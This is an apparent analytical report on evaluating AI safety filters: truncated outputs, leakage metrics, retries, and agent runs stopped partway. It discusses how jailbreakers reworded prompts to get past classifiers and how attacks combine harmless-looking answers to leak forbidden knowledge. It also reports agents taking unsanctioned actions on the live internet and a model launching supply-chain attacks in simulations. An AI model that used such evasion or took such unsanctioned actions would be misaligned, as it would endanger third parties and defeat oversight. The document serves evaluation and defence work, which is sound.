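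Filters can also make a difference between models much harder to detect. If the two filters let through the same fraction of successful attacks whichever model they guard, attacks would succeed 0.57% of the time against the helpful-only model and 0.5% of the time against the model trained to refuse. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 160,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With the filters off, detecting the gap between 16% and 14% would take about 5,000 prompts per model.

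The 14% comes from prompts that participants had reworded to get past the filters, which someone attacking the bare model would have no reason to do, so it is not a general measure of how easily people can misuse that model. In the separate test on chemical weapons, where 86% of attempts succeeded without filters, Sharma and colleagues had first removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Because results depend on the prompts as well as the model, a comparison with filters on and off needs to use the same prompts in both conditions.

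When Anthropic assessed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it decided for each test whether to use the filtered or the unfiltered model. Its system card presents Mythos 5 as the measure of underlying capability and Fable 5 as the measure of what the public gets.

| Test | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on turning known browser flaws into working attacks | Mythos 5, safeguards off | 10.75 of 16 milestones on average, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 |
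| Single harmful requests through the API | Both | Harmless responses to 97.09% from Mythos 5 and 96.94% from Fable 5 |
| Main audit of behaviour in simulated scenarios | Mythos 5, safeguards off | About as open to misuse as Opus 4.8 |
| Smaller audit of attempted misuse | Fable 5, safeguards on | Less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 |
| Automated attacker on short cybersecurity tasks | Fable 5, safeguards on | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards |

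Whether a filter masks anything depends on whether the test covers the subjects the filter looks for. On single harmful requests, the safeguards made no measurable difference, since the gap of 0.15 points is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Those requests covered 16 policy areas, many of them outside the subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers look for, and the model already handled about 97% of them harmlessly. In cybersecurity, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Anthropic published no capability results for Fable 5, saying they would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

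ExploitBench comes closest to scoring the withheld text. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns of a possible 300. Mythos 5 made five attempts at each of 41 flaws in two versions of the test, also 410 runs in total. Anthropic therefore probably applied Fable 5's classifiers to runs that Mythos 5 was allowed to finish. If so, it has a record of what Mythos 5 did in each run and of the turn at which the filter would have stopped it. Someone with that record could count the milestones Mythos 5 reached before the flag and those that stopping the run would have prevented.

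The smaller audit is harder to interpret because a second model finished many of its cases. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 played someone trying to misuse the system, in about 440 investigations of up to 50 actions each. In more than half of the conversations, Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request and Opus 4.8 took over and completed the case. The score therefore reflects Fable 5, its filters and Opus 4.8 together. It is a fair measure of what a user with the fallback would encounter, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have written in the cases it didn't finish. The main audit isn't a direct substitute, because it covered a much wider range of scenarios and gave the investigator more room.

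OpenAI avoids the problem of stopped responses in many of its tests by leaving the filters out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model OpenAI released in September 2026. For its main tests on harmful conversations, OpenAI ran the model without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour met the company's standard. Its jailbreak tests also attacked the model directly, and OpenAI acknowledges that they measure only one layer of the protection. With no filter to block responses, OpenAI could grade every answer in full. The scores show how the model behaves in deliberately difficult conversations, and tightening a filter alone would not raise them.

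OpenAI left protections on for some tests in the same card. It tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that group in place, and it ran some conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These scores don't describe the bare model, so a reader can't compare them directly with the others.

A count of blocks is least informative when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software the target depends on.

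If a cybersecurity filter stopped such a run, a log of blocks would show only an attempted cyberattack, which an analyst could easily blame on a malicious user. Only the text and actions leading up to the block would show that the model had started the attack itself. The model's developer would want to correct this fault in training even if the filter caught every case.

### The case for testing the whole system

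One objection to scoring the withheld text is that people outside the laboratory use the model only with its filters, which are as legitimate a part of the product as the training that teaches the model to refuse. On the bug-bounty prompts, reporting only the 14% would have overstated what participants could get from the filtered system by a factor of 28.

After agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took harmful actions on the internet, AISI said in a statement quoted by Mobile Europe that it had disabled the developers' classifiers to find the models' maximum capability. It called this common practice and said the public can't buy the models in that configuration.

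Developers can also have good reasons to rely on the filter for some of a system's safety. A model trained to refuse more readily will tend to refuse more harmless requests, and the developer can't easily undo that for a hospital or a security company. A filter can be adjusted in an afternoon or lifted for a vetted customer. If testers scored only the model without its filter, a developer who chose this design would look reckless even if its users were as well protected as other developers' users.

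How much weight the bare model deserves depends on how often people get past the filter, and on who they are. Suppose the filter is missing for a share f of requests, chosen at random. The overall success rate of the bug-bounty prompts would then be

(1 − f) × 0.5% + f × 14%

If the filter were down for 1% of requests, the overall success rate would be about 0.64%, not much worse than 0.5%. The unfiltered requests would account for half of all successes only if f reached about 3.4%. Testing the whole system therefore gives nearly the right answer when failures are brief and random.

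A person who finds a reliable way past the filter can use it on every request, so for that person f is close to 1, and someone who steals the weights avoids the filter entirely. These are also the people most likely to want the harmful text. Anthropic aims for its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't expect them to be perfectly robust. The bare model's rate is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user gets today but a much better guide to what a successful attacker could get, provided the attack doesn't make the model less capable.

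The two figures can also lead to different decisions. A low rate with filters on supports releasing the product, but if the rate is high with filters off, there is reason to invest in the model's own training, guard its weights more closely, and think hard before giving anyone an unfiltered version.

### Who can read what the user never saw

Outside testers usually can't see withheld text. They receive a stop reason, perhaps a fragment, and at best a count of the tokens the model produced. They can run the model without a filter if its weights are public, or if the developer grants special access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for AISI. Otherwise they have to report a range or rely on the provider's figures.

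Testing without filters carries its own risks. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity classifiers disabled. AISI had intentionally allowed internet access. The classifiers might not have recognised some of these actions, so not all 19 can be blamed on the missing filters. A provider that lets a model continue after a block can discard harmful text but can't undo an attack on a real company, so tests of agents that continue past the block need a simulated or closed environment.

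Storing withheld text creates a different risk, because someone could steal it. If a filter for weapons instructions worked well, the provider's records would hold the model's most dangerous answers, sorted by subject. Letting the model finish each answer would make those records more complete and more useful to a thief. Records of mistaken blocks are sensitive too, because they contain ordinary people's questions about their illnesses, medicines or employer's network security.

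A provider can reduce both risks by keeping less text. It could have an automated grader score each answer immediately, then save the score and delete the text, while keeping a small random sample under tight access so people can check the grader. Nobody could then regrade the deleted answers if the grader turned out to be wrong or the definition of harm changed. If the provider instead deleted all the text immediately without scoring it, it would know no more than an outsider about what the filter withheld.

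A provider could let outsiders use the result without releasing the text by publishing how many responses its filter stopped, how many of those it read, how it chose them, and how many it found harmful. For the 100 responses above, those four facts would be enough to narrow the range from 10%–35% to 18%–33%. Readers would still have to trust the provider's grading, unless an independent tester could read the same sample on the provider's premises.

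## Whether a fragment can be judged without its ending

The released text is usually just the opening of an answer, and the same opening can lead to full instructions or to a refusal. Some testers grade the fragment as it stands, because it is all the user received. Others consider how the answer would have continued, because an opening with no harmful facts can still show that the model was complying with the request.

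The table returns to the service that forbids baking advice. A filter stops four answers to a request for a sourdough recipe.

| Released text | How the answer would have continued | Key points released | Verdict on the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You want to bake a sourdough loaf at home, from a live starter." | A refusal | 0 | Harmless |
| "Of course! Here is a complete guide to sourdough." | Cheerful remarks about baking, with no steps | 0 | Harmless |
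| "Of course! Here is a complete guide to sourdough." | A full recipe | 0 | Harmful |
| "Feed the starter twice a day until it doubles in size." | An apology and a refusal | 1 | Harmless, if the grader goes by the refusal |

The second and third fragments are identical, so no grader could tell from the text alone which one was leading to a recipe. The fourth user has a useful instruction, even though the model then refused.

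Grading the fragment as it stands is the better way to measure leakage. A tester needs the ending for other purposes, such as deciding whether the stop was a mistake or estimating how much harm it prevented. These tasks are hard to keep apart in practice, because people and classifiers tend to grade an opening by how it seems likely to end.

### Openings that mislead

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a truncated answer that looked much more harmful than the full answers from an attempt to reproduce it. An earlier paper had reported that a jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed part of an answer that seemed to contain instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent, and the full responses they printed contained nothing a reader could act on. Because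 these were new answers, the original may have continued differently.

Their remedy was a grader that scores how useful a response is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and rates the other two qualities on a five-point scale, which the software converts to a range from 0 to 1. This works well for an answer that never gets beyond promising help, but it can go wrong on the fourth baking answer. If the grader rates the released sentence 0.5 for both qualities, the fragment scores 0.5. The complete answer contains the same sentence, but if the grader marks the whole answer as a refusal, the score is 0 and the leak goes undetected.

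Classifiers trained only on complete responses commonly make the opposite error, flagging harmless text as harmful. Li and colleagues tested four models, including the 7-billion-parameter model from the discussion of timing, first on complete responses and then on the same responses as they grew.

| Classifier | Harmless flagged, complete text | Harmless flagged, growing text | Harmful caught, complete text | Harmful caught, growing text |
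|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

All four classifiers flagged at least three times as many harmless responses when they checked the text as it grew, rather than once it was complete. Three of them also caught slightly more harmful responses. Li and colleagues had already chosen the number of alarms needed to stop a response, from 1 to 10, based on what worked best on separate data. The larger Qwen models did worse on harmless text, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

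Yu and colleagues found the same problem in published filters. The F1 score in the table combines the share of harmful responses a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. Both columns show results on StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues' own test set.

| Filter | F1 on complete responses | Harmless responses flagged at any point as they grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, used as a filter | 95.8 | 7.4% |
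| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 91.0 | 27.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, used as a filter | 87.9 | 9.8% |

WildGuard-7B's F1 score on complete responses means that it made about one error, either a miss or a false alarm, for every ten harmful responses it caught. But it flagged nearly half of the harmless responses at some point before they ended. Part of this gap probably arises because StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and a model may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it. GPT-5.5 did well on both measures on this test set, but it flagged 25% and 29% of harmless responses on two others, so using a more capable judge doesn't reliably solve the problem.

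Training on unfinished responses doesn't remove the problem either. According to the copy of SentGuard's model card on the hosting platform FriendliAI, the filter may still block harmless responses that restate a harmful topic before declining, even in its more lenient setting. The first baking answer is one such response.

The opening of a response can also look safer than the full response. Li and colleagues give the example of a response that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. Someone who read only the first sentence would take it for a refusal.

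### Guessing the rest before blocking

A filter can try to predict the ending before it acts. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary streaming filter, which might stop a response at the word "overdose" even if the passage is about preventing one. When that filter flags a response, a second component briefly summarizes what is likely to follow, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

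To train the second component, Wang and colleagues cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the summaries and the reasoning. They used another model to compare each summary with the real ending and discarded the poor matches.

Adding the second component cut the average share of responses wrongly blocked from 28.7% to 7.2% on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, which suggests that most of the first filter's mistakes were avoidable. The average success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

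The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting the ending, because Wang and colleagues removed the prediction and the reasoning together. A related filter that read the complete response without reasoning about it still blocked 17.1% of the harmless answers, while one that also reasoned about it blocked 10.6%, so reasoning seems to account for a good part of the improvement.

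The second verdict also takes time, since the component can write up to 1,024 tokens while the protected model continues its answer. If the service keeps sending text during the wait, the user receives more of a harmful answer before the better decision arrives.

### Sampling many endings

A single predicted ending hides how uncertain the prediction is. A tester with access to the model can instead have it finish the same opening many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A judge then labels each complete answer, and the harmful share becomes the opening's risk:

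risk = (number of complete answers judged harmful) / (number of endings sampled)

If 12 of 16 continuations of "Of course! Here is a complete guide to sourdough" contain a recipe and 4 contain only pleasantries, the risk is 75%.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, used this method to train a filter. They took openings of 5 to 15 tokens from three open models, sampled 16 endings of up to 512 tokens for each, and trained a classifier, CalibEval, to judge the results. The filter then learned to estimate the share judged harmful from the opening alone, so it doesn't have to sample endings during a live response. It receives the 50 most likely candidates for each token, with their probabilities, while most filters receive only the token the model chose.

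When a well-calibrated filter assigns openings a 30% risk, about 30% of their sampled endings are harmful. Huang and colleagues measured calibration in two ways, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the filter's estimate and the share of sampled endings that are harmful. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the estimates into ten bands and compares the average estimate in each band with the average harmful share. The table gives each result after ten tokens, beside the best result from any of 13 other methods.

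| Model and source of prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B, SEval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama3-8B, PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama3-8B, WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| Llama3-8B, SEval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
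| Gemma2-9B, PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Gemma2-9B, WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma2-9B, SEval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

According to the abstract, the paper's method has the best calibration in all nine settings. That is true of the Brier score, but another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) on Llama3-8B with the SEval prompts. A Brier score of 0.014 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, and 0.115 to about 34.

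Much of ProbGuard's lead comes from predicting whether harm will follow, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream, the strongest rival on average, judges only the text so far. Qwen3Guard-Stream can therefore be right to call ten words safe and still get a poor Brier score if harm is likely to follow. ProbGuard's unusual input seems to matter much less. When Huang and colleagues trained a version on the chosen tokens alone, its Brier score on the first row was 0.016, nearly as good as the full version's 0.014.

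### How far to trust a sampled risk

Sampling 16 endings gives only a rough estimate of the share that are harmful for any one opening. If a tenth of all possible endings are harmful, a sample of 16 will contain none of them about 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the verdict of safe or unsafe differed from the verdict with 128 endings for 3.6% of openings when they sampled 16 endings, and for 0.8% when they sampled 64. The typical error with 16 endings was 7 points, so roughly a third of ProbGuard's squared error in the first row of the table may be noise in the target.

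The choice of judge matters more than the sample size. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on complete responses from the PKU dataset, using the labels that came with it.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| CalibEval | 94.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 49.0% |

If these rates carried over to the sampled answers, an opening with only harmless endings would have an average risk of about 6% according to CalibEval and 41% according to GPT-5. Sampling more endings would not close this gap. The large language models may be applying a broader definition of harm than the people who labelled the data. If so, a published risk means little unless the tester also states what the judge classifies as harmful.

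The 512-token limit introduces another error. If an answer has a long harmless introduction and turns harmful at token 600, the sample ends before the harmful part and the judge rates it harmless.

The result also depends on which model writes the endings. In ProbGuard's training data, the model that wrote the opening also writes the endings. For StreamGuard's training targets, Kavumba and colleagues generated four endings from each of four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. They scored the 16 complete answers with another filter, Qwen3Guard, and averaged the scores. At the last token of a response, the target is the response's actual label, since there is nothing left to predict.

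Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions of the filter on endings from a single model. The filter stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time when trained on endings from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when trained on endings from Qwen2.5 7B. Both versions were tested on the same harmful responses, so the difference came from what the two models tended to write next. Kavumba and colleagues warn against using a model that refuses too readily, because its refusals would make dangerous openings look safe.

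A mixture of models suits a filter that has to work on many services. To find out what one service would have written, a tester should sample from that service's model, given the user's full request.

### Expected harm is not leakage

A sampled risk describes answers the user never received, so it can't replace a score for the released text. The third baking fragment might have a risk of 75% and a leakage of zero. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ProbGuard judged jailbroken answers from Qwen3-8B after ten tokens, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 54% to 0.8% on one set of prompts and from 38% to 0.7% on another. Ten tokens seldom contain much harmful content, so a tester who reported each opening's risk as leakage would count nearly all the harm the filter prevented as harm it let through. The tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

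The two quantities can also differ in the other direction. If the judge treats any answer that ends in a refusal as harmless, the instruction to feed the starter could have a risk near zero, even though the user has already learned a key point. If the judge counts that instruction as harmful in itself, the risk is close to 100% whatever follows. An opening that has released nothing yet but always leads to a recipe could have the same risk.

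Sampled endings are more informative when the tester grades them with the rubric instead of a yes-or-no judge. The harm that the stop prevented is then

prevented = (average points in the complete answers) − (points in the released text)

Suppose a filter stops a sourdough answer after the salt, when the released text has 3 points. If 16 sampled endings bring the complete answers to an average of 7, the stop prevented about 4 points. An unfiltered answer written from the beginning is a less reliable comparison, because it might be organized differently and cover the same three points much later. A report should include both the points released and the points prevented, since a filter that releases 3 points and prevents 4 has done less well than one that prevents 4 and releases none.

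### Points gained by length

A grader can also score a complete answer too generously. A rubric deducts nothing for wrong advice, so an answer can collect points just by being very long, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 bug-bounty programme.

An invented 5,000-word answer about sourdough lists five oven temperatures, five ratios of flour to water, five amounts of salt and five lengths for the first rise. One value in each list is right, and a lenient grader awards 4 points, enough to pass the half-detail rule. A reader who picks one value from each list at random has a 1 in 625 chance of getting all four right.

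Stopping a 5,000-word answer partway doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because half of it is still longer than most complete answers. The tester could grade only as many words as an average unfiltered answer contains, but that would miss a correct recipe on the last page. A better check is to have a non-expert write down one definite procedure using only the released text, and then grade that procedure. This would usually remove most of the long answer's points without lowering the score of a short, clear fragment.

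### Testing graders on cut text

Figures for how well graders agree with people don't necessarily apply to stopped responses. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 complete model responses and took the median rating as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, their grader's average error was 0.077 overall, but 0.196 on responses that people rated above zero. The overall error is lower largely because useless responses are easy to score. Fragments with some useful content are likely to be closer to the responses rated above zero, which are harder to score.

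A study of how well graders judge fragments could start with a few hundred complete answers. These should include answers that give full instructions, promise help but never give it, restate the request and then refuse, or open with a warning and then help. Researchers would cut each answer at several random points and also where a real filter stops it. The filter's cuts matter because filters stop answers where the text looks dangerous, and graders may find those fragments hardest to judge.

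One group of specialists would see only a fragment and list the useful information in it. A second group would see the complete answer, with the cut marked, and list the useful information before the cut. If the two lists differ, knowing the ending has changed how people read the same words. Model graders would do both tasks. They would also separately estimate the chance that the answer turns harmful, and the researchers could check those estimates against sampled endings. No specialist should see two cuts of the same answer, since the longer one would show how the shorter one continues.

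If graders agree with specialists about 90% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 fragments for each kind of answer and cut. The specialists also have to grade some of the same fragments independently, because a model grader that disagrees with a specialist no more often than two specialists disagree with each other may be as accurate as the task allows.

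## Whether small leaks add up over retries and agent actions

A user who receives part of an answer before a filter stops it can keep that part and send the request again, and the next response may release a different part. To measure how much help someone could get, a tester has to combine everything that person received across attempts. So far we have scored each response separately, which suits a filter that checks one response or one conversation at a time and gives a rate that doesn't depend on how many times the tester retries.

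A leakage figure that combines all of one person's attempts grows with the number of attempts, so any filter that leaks will look bad after enough of them. The figure means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts it includes.

### The arithmetic of asking again

If each attempt releases a given key point with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of having the point after n attempts is

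1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance is 5% after one attempt, about 64% after 20 and 90% after 45.

The effect can be even larger for a whole answer. Suppose the unfiltered sourdough answer has 8 points, and each response has an independent 5% chance of releasing each point. The table compares grading 20 responses one at a time with grading their combined text, using the half-detail rule, which here means 4 points.

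| What the tester grades | Average points | Chance of reaching half the detail |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 20 responses, each on its own | 0.4 each | 0.7% that any of them does |
| 20 responses combined | 5.1 | 88% |

A tester who graded each response separately would almost always report that the filter had let nothing through, even though the user would usually have more than half the recipe.

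Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the formula's estimate too high or too low. It is too high when some points leak easily and others never do. If half the points leak 10% of the time and the other half never leak, the average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts the user has 44% of the points on average instead of the 64% the formula gives. In the extreme case, one point in 20 always gets out and the rest never do, so the user has 5% of the points after the first attempt and gains nothing from further attempts.

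Stopped responses may come close to that extreme. If the model always begins with the starter and the filter always stops it at the salt, 20 attempts produce only the same three points. The later steps leak only if the model changes the order or the filter stops it later.

The formula gives too low a figure when users learn from their failures. In Sharma and colleagues' bug-bounty programme, for example, most participants who resubmitted already knew which of their answers had passed. Requests within one conversation also build on each other. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a research post in which Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth.

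A tester can measure the growth directly, without assuming independence, by sending the request many times, merging the released text and grading the merged text after, say, 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts. Adding the separate scores would not work, because two fragments with 3 points each may hold 3 to 6 different points between them. The merged text may also contain contradictions. If five attempts give three different oven temperatures, a user who can't tell which is right has gained less than a full point.

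### What participants gathered across their reports

Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports because people can use several jailbreaks in practice. This raised the maximum number of questions answered at full detail only from five of ten to six.

This is some evidence against rapid accumulation, but the test was not designed to detect it. The team combined only what participants chose to submit, so it missed fragments that nobody thought worth reporting. The team also seems to have counted a question as answered only if a single report answered it well enough. Someone who combined halves of an answer from two reports would have had the full answer but received no credit for it.

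Combining results across people makes a bigger difference. At half the detail, four reports answered even the hardest question, so the participants together answered all ten, although no single report did. This matters only if attackers share what they find. A lone novice would not have had the other participants' answers, but members of a group might.

Retries also matter in Sharma and colleagues' illustrative model of a project with N steps. They treated the best participant's six questions out of ten as a 60% chance of getting full detail on each step. They think this overstates what an attacker could do, because the participant had feedback, the grading was imperfect, and the figure comes from the best of more than a hundred people. The 60% already reflects that person's retries, but the model doesn't include further attempts at the steps that fail.

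We can add retries to the model by assuming that each new try independently has the same 60% chance of giving full detail, and that the user recognises the better answer. The user still has a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50% chance with half the detail.

| Tries at each step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.15% |
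| 3 | 44% | 1.7% |
| No safeguards | 60% | 8% |

If failures are bad luck, then with three tries the filters would reduce the chance of finishing a 50-step project about fivefold, compared with tens of thousands of times in the original model. If the best participant failed on four questions because the answers were too hard to extract, more tries would not help and the first row would stand. The wide differences between questions suggest that difficulty explains a good part of the failures, so the truth probably lies between the rows. The large reduction for long projects depends heavily on whether failures come from luck or difficulty, which repeated attempts at the same question would test.

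### Leakage as a change in what the user believes

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure leakage by what the user learns instead of what the text contains. They argue that individually acceptable answers can together answer a forbidden question, so a filter that never releases a forbidden answer may still leak the information in it.

Their definition starts from a forbidden question with a known correct answer. Write p₀ for the probability that the user gives to that answer before using the model, and p₁ for the probability afterwards. Then

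leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a user who goes from 10% to 90% and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, although only the first has learned the answer. Multiplying the natural logarithm by p₁ gives scores of 1.98 and 0.02.

Suppose the forbidden question is how long the first rise of the sourdough takes, with four possible answers.

| Belief in the right answer before | Belief after | Leakage |
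|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 10% | −0.09 |

The first two rows could describe two responses, one that rules out two of the wrong answers and one that rules out the third. Their scores add up to 1.04, but comparing the user's belief before the first response and after the second gives 1.39. The first response scored low because the user was still unsure after reading it. Adding separate scores can therefore understate what the responses revealed together, even with a measure built for this purpose.

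The fourth row shows the same information reaching someone who already had a good idea of the answer, and the last row shows a response that misled the user. A rubric would score the released text the same regardless of what the reader already knew.

Glukhov and colleagues tested two attacks using multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They kept only questions that the filter Llama Guard 3 classed as unsafe, and used the same filter on the attacked model's inputs and outputs. A smaller model played the user and answered each question before and after the attack. Its probabilities at those two points gave p₀ and p₁. One attack was a conventional jailbreak, which succeeds only if the model gives a forbidden answer, while the other could succeed with answers that each looked acceptable on their own.

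| Attacking model | Attack | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Acceptable answers combined | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Conventional jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Acceptable answers combined | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | Conventional jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

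Combining acceptable answers leaked more in all four comparisons and set off the filter less often. The increase in leakage was statistically significant in all but chemistry with Mistral-7B. An attack typically took six exchanges, so a tester who graded single responses could have missed most of this leakage.

The measure is harder to apply outside such a test because it needs a question with a known answer and a record of the user's beliefs. A language model can supply probabilities for four options, but a person's beliefs about how to carry out a long procedure are hard to write down.

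### The price of a guaranteed limit

Glukhov and colleagues also ask what it would take to guarantee a limit on leakage over many exchanges. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one exchange below ε, even for the worst request and the worst-placed user. They prove that over k exchanges

total expected leakage ≤ kε + a term for the dependence between exchanges

The extra term is zero when the model's answers are fixed or independent of each other, given what the user already believed. The limit then grows in proportion to the number of exchanges. A provider that wants to keep the total below 0.5 over 20 exchanges has to keep each exchange below 0.025.

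One safeguard that meets such a limit returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = ε / (worst-case expected leakage of one answer), up to a maximum of 1

If a single answer could leak 1 in the worst case, t would be 0.025, so users would get an answer to one request in 40 and an empty reply to the rest. Usefulness would fall by a factor of 40, because empty replies don't help users. To cover 100 exchanges, the provider could answer only one request in 200.

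More sophisticated safeguards can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit on the usefulness of any safeguard. A harmless user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something permitted. The loss of usefulness therefore mainly affects people whose legitimate questions overlap with dangerous ones, such as chemists.

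The proof is sound as a warning about guarantees, but it is less informative about ordinary filters. It covers the worst possible user, and a provider has no practical way to calculate the worst-case leakage over every possible request. It also requires the safeguard to leak nothing when it returns an empty reply, and a stopped response fails this condition if the user has already received harmful text. Finally, the proof assumes that the user can start fresh conversations and that the safeguard ignores earlier ones, but a provider that keeps a history for each account can respond to a pattern of requests.

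Some systems already take earlier exchanges in a conversation into account. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 declined later requests in a simulated influence campaign, citing what the earlier answers had assembled. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, tested on a version of Opus 4.8, recognised a wider pattern once enough pieces appeared together. A tester who sends each request in a new conversation would not see these effects and could overestimate what a single conversation releases. A user would also avoid these effects by starting new conversations.

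### What an agent has done before the stop

An agent takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, then reads the result and chooses the next action. A service can hold back a command until a filter has checked it, but once the command has run, stopping the agent doesn't undo it. Files the agent created may remain on the user's machine, and a message it sent has reached its recipient. The leakage from a stopped agent is therefore everything harmful it achieved before it was stopped.

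*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides a scale for measuring this in cybersecurity. Lee and Brumley object that existing tests count a crash as a successful attack, which hides the harder work of turning the crash into control of the target. They divide that work into 16 steps, called flags. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the flags fall into five tiers, from reaching the vulnerable code to taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each flag, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

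The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt and 10.75 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early.

Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, for a block rate of 99.3%. To calculate the leakage, a tester would need to know how many of the 16 flags the agent had reached before the safeguards intervened. The cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's system card doesn't give that number.

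The published averages allow only rough guesses. If Mythos 5 collected its flags at an even pace over 300 turns, it would have about one by turn 27. If it usually finished within 60 turns, it would have nearly five by that turn. Progress is unlikely to be even, since the early steps are easier and the agent starts with the patch.

An average of 27 turns can also hide late stops. The average would be about the same if the safeguards had stopped about 70 of the 407 runs at turn 150 and the rest on the first turn. A tester should therefore publish the progress made in each run, along with the results of the three runs that the safeguards never flagged. It would also help to define "flag", because the system card uses the word both for the first classifier's alarm and for the decision that triggers a fallback.

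Outside testers could do part of this work. The unofficial collection *exploitbench results* makes transcripts and records of agents' actions easy to find, and testers could use them to work out how many steps a given model typically completes in 27 turns. The records don't show when Fable 5's classifiers would have intervened, but testers could use them to measure the model's pace instead of guessing that it is even.

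Any such score depends heavily on which step counts as success. In another of Anthropic's tests, OSS-Fuzz, agents look for flaws in widely used open-source software. Mythos 5 produced at least a memory-related crash on 80% of about 830 targets, gained at least the ability to write to memory improperly on 32%, and took control of the program on 13 (under 2%). If a filter had stopped all these runs just before the last step, a tester who counted only complete attacks would record no leakage, even though the user would have hundreds of crashes and many partial attacks.

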